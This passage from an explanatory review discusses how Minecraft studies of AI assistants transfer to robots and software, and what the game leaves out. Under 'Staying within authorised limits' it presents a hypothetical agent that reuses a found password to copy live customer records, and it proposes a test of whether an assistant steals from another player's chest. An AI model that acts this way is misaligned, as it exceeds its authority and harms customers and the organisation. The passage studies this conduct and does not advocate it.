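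The group then put the agent in control of a small robot car without further training. Simple rules translated its key presses into movements, so that "forward" moved the car ten centimetres. In the harder test, the car had to drive around a paper box to reach a yellow ball. The agent succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 for the version without reinforcement learning. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the result is promising but needs more trials. Both versions had learned from Minecraft recordings, so the comparison measures the value of further practice in the game.

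The agent often failed to reach objects at medium or long range, and in a long-distance test it did worse in a marble hallway than in another indoor setting. The car's camera was much lower than a Minecraft player's eyes, so floor and blank walls filled much of the picture. The car also hit obstacles or got stuck while turning. The course around the box was easy compared with the Minecraft tasks.

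This agent took its instructions as pictures rather than words. When the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to STEVE-1, which takes typed instructions, its success rate stayed near zero. STEVE-1 is a different model, so this isn't a clean comparison between words and pictures. Still, the best evidence of transfer from Minecraft to a physical robot doesn't involve language.

The transfer studies test whether learning to see and move in a game helps a network control a robot. CraftAssist and AssistanceZero rely on software for most of the seeing and moving, so that researchers can study how an assistant works out what a player wants. The transfer studies don't test whether practice at asking questions or accepting corrections in Minecraft helps anywhere else, which limits what we can learn from them about assistants.

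The Minecraft experiments don't test software assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested using assistance games to train programming assistants, but didn't try it. A simple experiment would be to train a language model on the unclear building instructions in the IGLU data and test whether it then asks better questions about an ambiguous request to edit a spreadsheet. It would need to be compared with an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of other text.

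### What the game takes for granted

Without measurements of transfer, the best way to judge which results might carry over is to compare Minecraft with the setting where an assistant would work. The game makes several things easier, and each of these affects different results.

The first is exact perception. In the earlier example of a wall, an assistant saw a player break one block in the fourth row, and its belief that the wall should be three rows high rose from 0.50 to 0.94. Suppose instead that it watched through a camera that never missed a broken block but wrongly reported one in 10% of the cases where the block was still there. The same report would then raise its belief to only

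$$\frac{0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10}{(0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10) + (0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10)} = \frac{0.37}{0.488} \approx 0.76$$

A robot would therefore probably infer goals more slowly than AssistanceZero does. The problem is smaller for software assistants, because a program can usually read a document or table exactly.

Minecraft actions also rarely fail. In the earlier calculation, CraftAssist's parser and an assumed memory search together got 68% of commands right. If the assistant also had to grasp the object and succeeded 80% of the time, it would complete only 55% of commands. Unreliable actions also make it harder to learn from users. Sun and colleagues' workers could attribute an error to the parser or the vision model because the agent reliably acted on the output of those parts. If a robot drops a cup, its user may not know whether it chose the wrong cup, gripped it badly or misinterpreted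 the command as an instruction to put the cup down there.

Players can undo most mistakes with little loss. In MBAG, removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pair loses only 0.05 points if either player corrects the mistake at the next step. This makes it reasonable for an assistant to try something and wait for a reaction. The human Builders who placed blocks and then typed "like that?" were doing much the same.

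That habit would be dangerous for an assistant that sends emails. In the earlier illustration, asking a question was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 20%. If asking still takes two actions, but sending a confidential file to the wrong person does as much harm as 2,000 wasted actions, the threshold drops to 0.1%. The reasoning still holds, but we can't learn from the Minecraft studies what the threshold should be elsewhere, or whether an assistant can estimate such small chances of error.

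Minecraft also has a short list of objects, and AssistanceZero relies on this when it predicts the finished house cell by cell. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the method would scale to a place like a kitchen. The short list matters less for language models, which have words for nearly everything, but they still have to match each word to the right object in front of them.

Szlam and colleagues also counted on players to find an assistant's mistakes amusing. Most of the later studies used paid workers or volunteers in short sessions, so even in Minecraft there is little evidence that players would tolerate the mistakes for long. Someone whose assistant has just damaged a spreadsheet has even less reason to keep using it and explain what it did wrong.

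Most of these experiments also involve only the player and the assistant. In MBAG, for example, the assistant succeeds if it gives one human what they want. At work, one person's request often affects somebody else, as when an assistant frees up an afternoon by cancelling a colleague's meeting. BASALT came closer to testing this by asking agents not to harm the village. High ratings from the player show only that the assistant pleased the person giving the orders, so researchers could go further by using a shared server and having a player ask for a road that would cut through another player's garden.

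Finally, Minecraft contains almost no private information, so giving an assistant free access to the game's state does little harm. The assistant can search every house it knows about to work out which one a player means by "the blue house". An office assistant looking for "the letter from the clinic" might find it fastest by searching everybody's mail, including messages the user has no right to see. Results from an assistant with free access to the game's state can't show how well it would work with restricted access, or whether it would respect the restrictions.

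### Staying within authorised limits

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to look for security flaws in a test copy of its website. The agent finds a password there that also works on the live site, and uses it to copy customer records so that its report is more convincing. It has completed the task, but nobody authorised it to enter the live site.

The Minecraft studies in this field measure whether an assistant built the right thing, asked a sensible question or saved the player some work. They don't measure whether it overstepped its authority, and it has few chances to do so because they rarely put anything off limits. An agent could score well on all of these measures and still use a password it had no right to if that helped with its task.

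A Minecraft study could test a simple version of the problem by having a player ask for a stone hut when the nearest stone is in another player's chest. The assistant could dig its own stone, ask the owner or steal from the chest, and the researchers would score any theft separately from the hut. They could also make the honest options slower to find out how slow they must be before the assistant steals. Such a test would cost little and do no harm, but an agent that leaves a chest alone in the game might still ignore access rules on a server outside it. Researchers would have to compare its behaviour in both places before using the game results to predict misbehaviour elsewhere.

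### What the game gets right

Many of the problems between players and assistants also arise outside Minecraft. "The second orange" changed meaning when the Builder removed a block, just as "the second paragraph" changes meaning when an editor deletes the first. "The same thing on the other side" could mean a copy or a mirror image in a drawing program too. An assistant that edits a document while its user is typing has to decide whether the user has finished, as a Builder does.

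Davidson, Fourney and colleagues found similar trouble with reference in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tested 32 language models on small mazes drawn with text symbols. Two copies of the same model each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and they had to agree on every move. They could describe the maze in any way.

In one conversation, the first agent gave the row before the column, but the second read the column first. Neither agent noticed the problem initially because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems. An Architect and a Builder who disagree about which way is "left" have much the same problem.

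The experiment also separated the difficulty of the maze from the difficulty of talking about it. Davidson and colleagues gave a single model both halves of the map and found that about a third of the models did significantly worse than with one complete map. Nearly all the models did worse when two copies of the same model had to solve the maze together than they had alone. Pairs tended to do better when they established shared terms, such as where the start was. OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger models, began by specifying a coordinate system and its starting position, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols.

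These were conversations between AI models about an artificial puzzle, so they don't show how people would cope. But they make it less likely that confusion over reference is just a quirk of Minecraft. They also suggest trying a version of the game assistant that agrees on directions with the player before it places the first block.

Minecraft's main advantage is that it lets researchers study these problems easily with real people. Repeating Laidlaw and colleagues' human study with a robot would require hardware, safety precautions and someone to reset the blocks after each session, and many failures would come from the robot's grip. In Minecraft, the researchers could reset the world and record every action. The game is therefore useful for finding out whether people correct an assistant by talking or by rebuilding, and for comparing ways of responding to them. A method that annoys players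 even when perception and movement are nearly perfect probably needs more work before anyone tries it on a robot.

### How tests in real software differ

Researchers can also test software assistants in the kinds of programs they would use. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent written tasks in ordinary computer programs, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and checks the results with scripts. Such a test can catch failures that wouldn't come up in Minecraft, such as not finding a menu or damaging a file format. But the agent usually works from a single instruction, so the test reveals little about how it would handle a person who watches, interrupts and changes their mind.

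*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) adds a conversation and a set of rules. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent might have to refuse a refund that the company's policy forbids, even if the customer insists. A program then compares the company's database with the correct result. This tests whether the agent follows company policy when a user wants something else. The Minecraft studies hardly test this. However, a simulated customer may be more patient or consistent than a real one, and the agent and customer don't share a workspace where the customer can point at a mistake or fix it.

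The human studies in Minecraft, by contrast, show how people react to an assistant that is changing something in front of them, but they leave out most of the rules and consequences of real work. Ellis and colleagues' study came closer to covering both, because 18 programmers used the assistant for programming. However, its main results were about which assistant people preferred and which suggestions they accepted, rather than whether the assistant did only what it was allowed to do.
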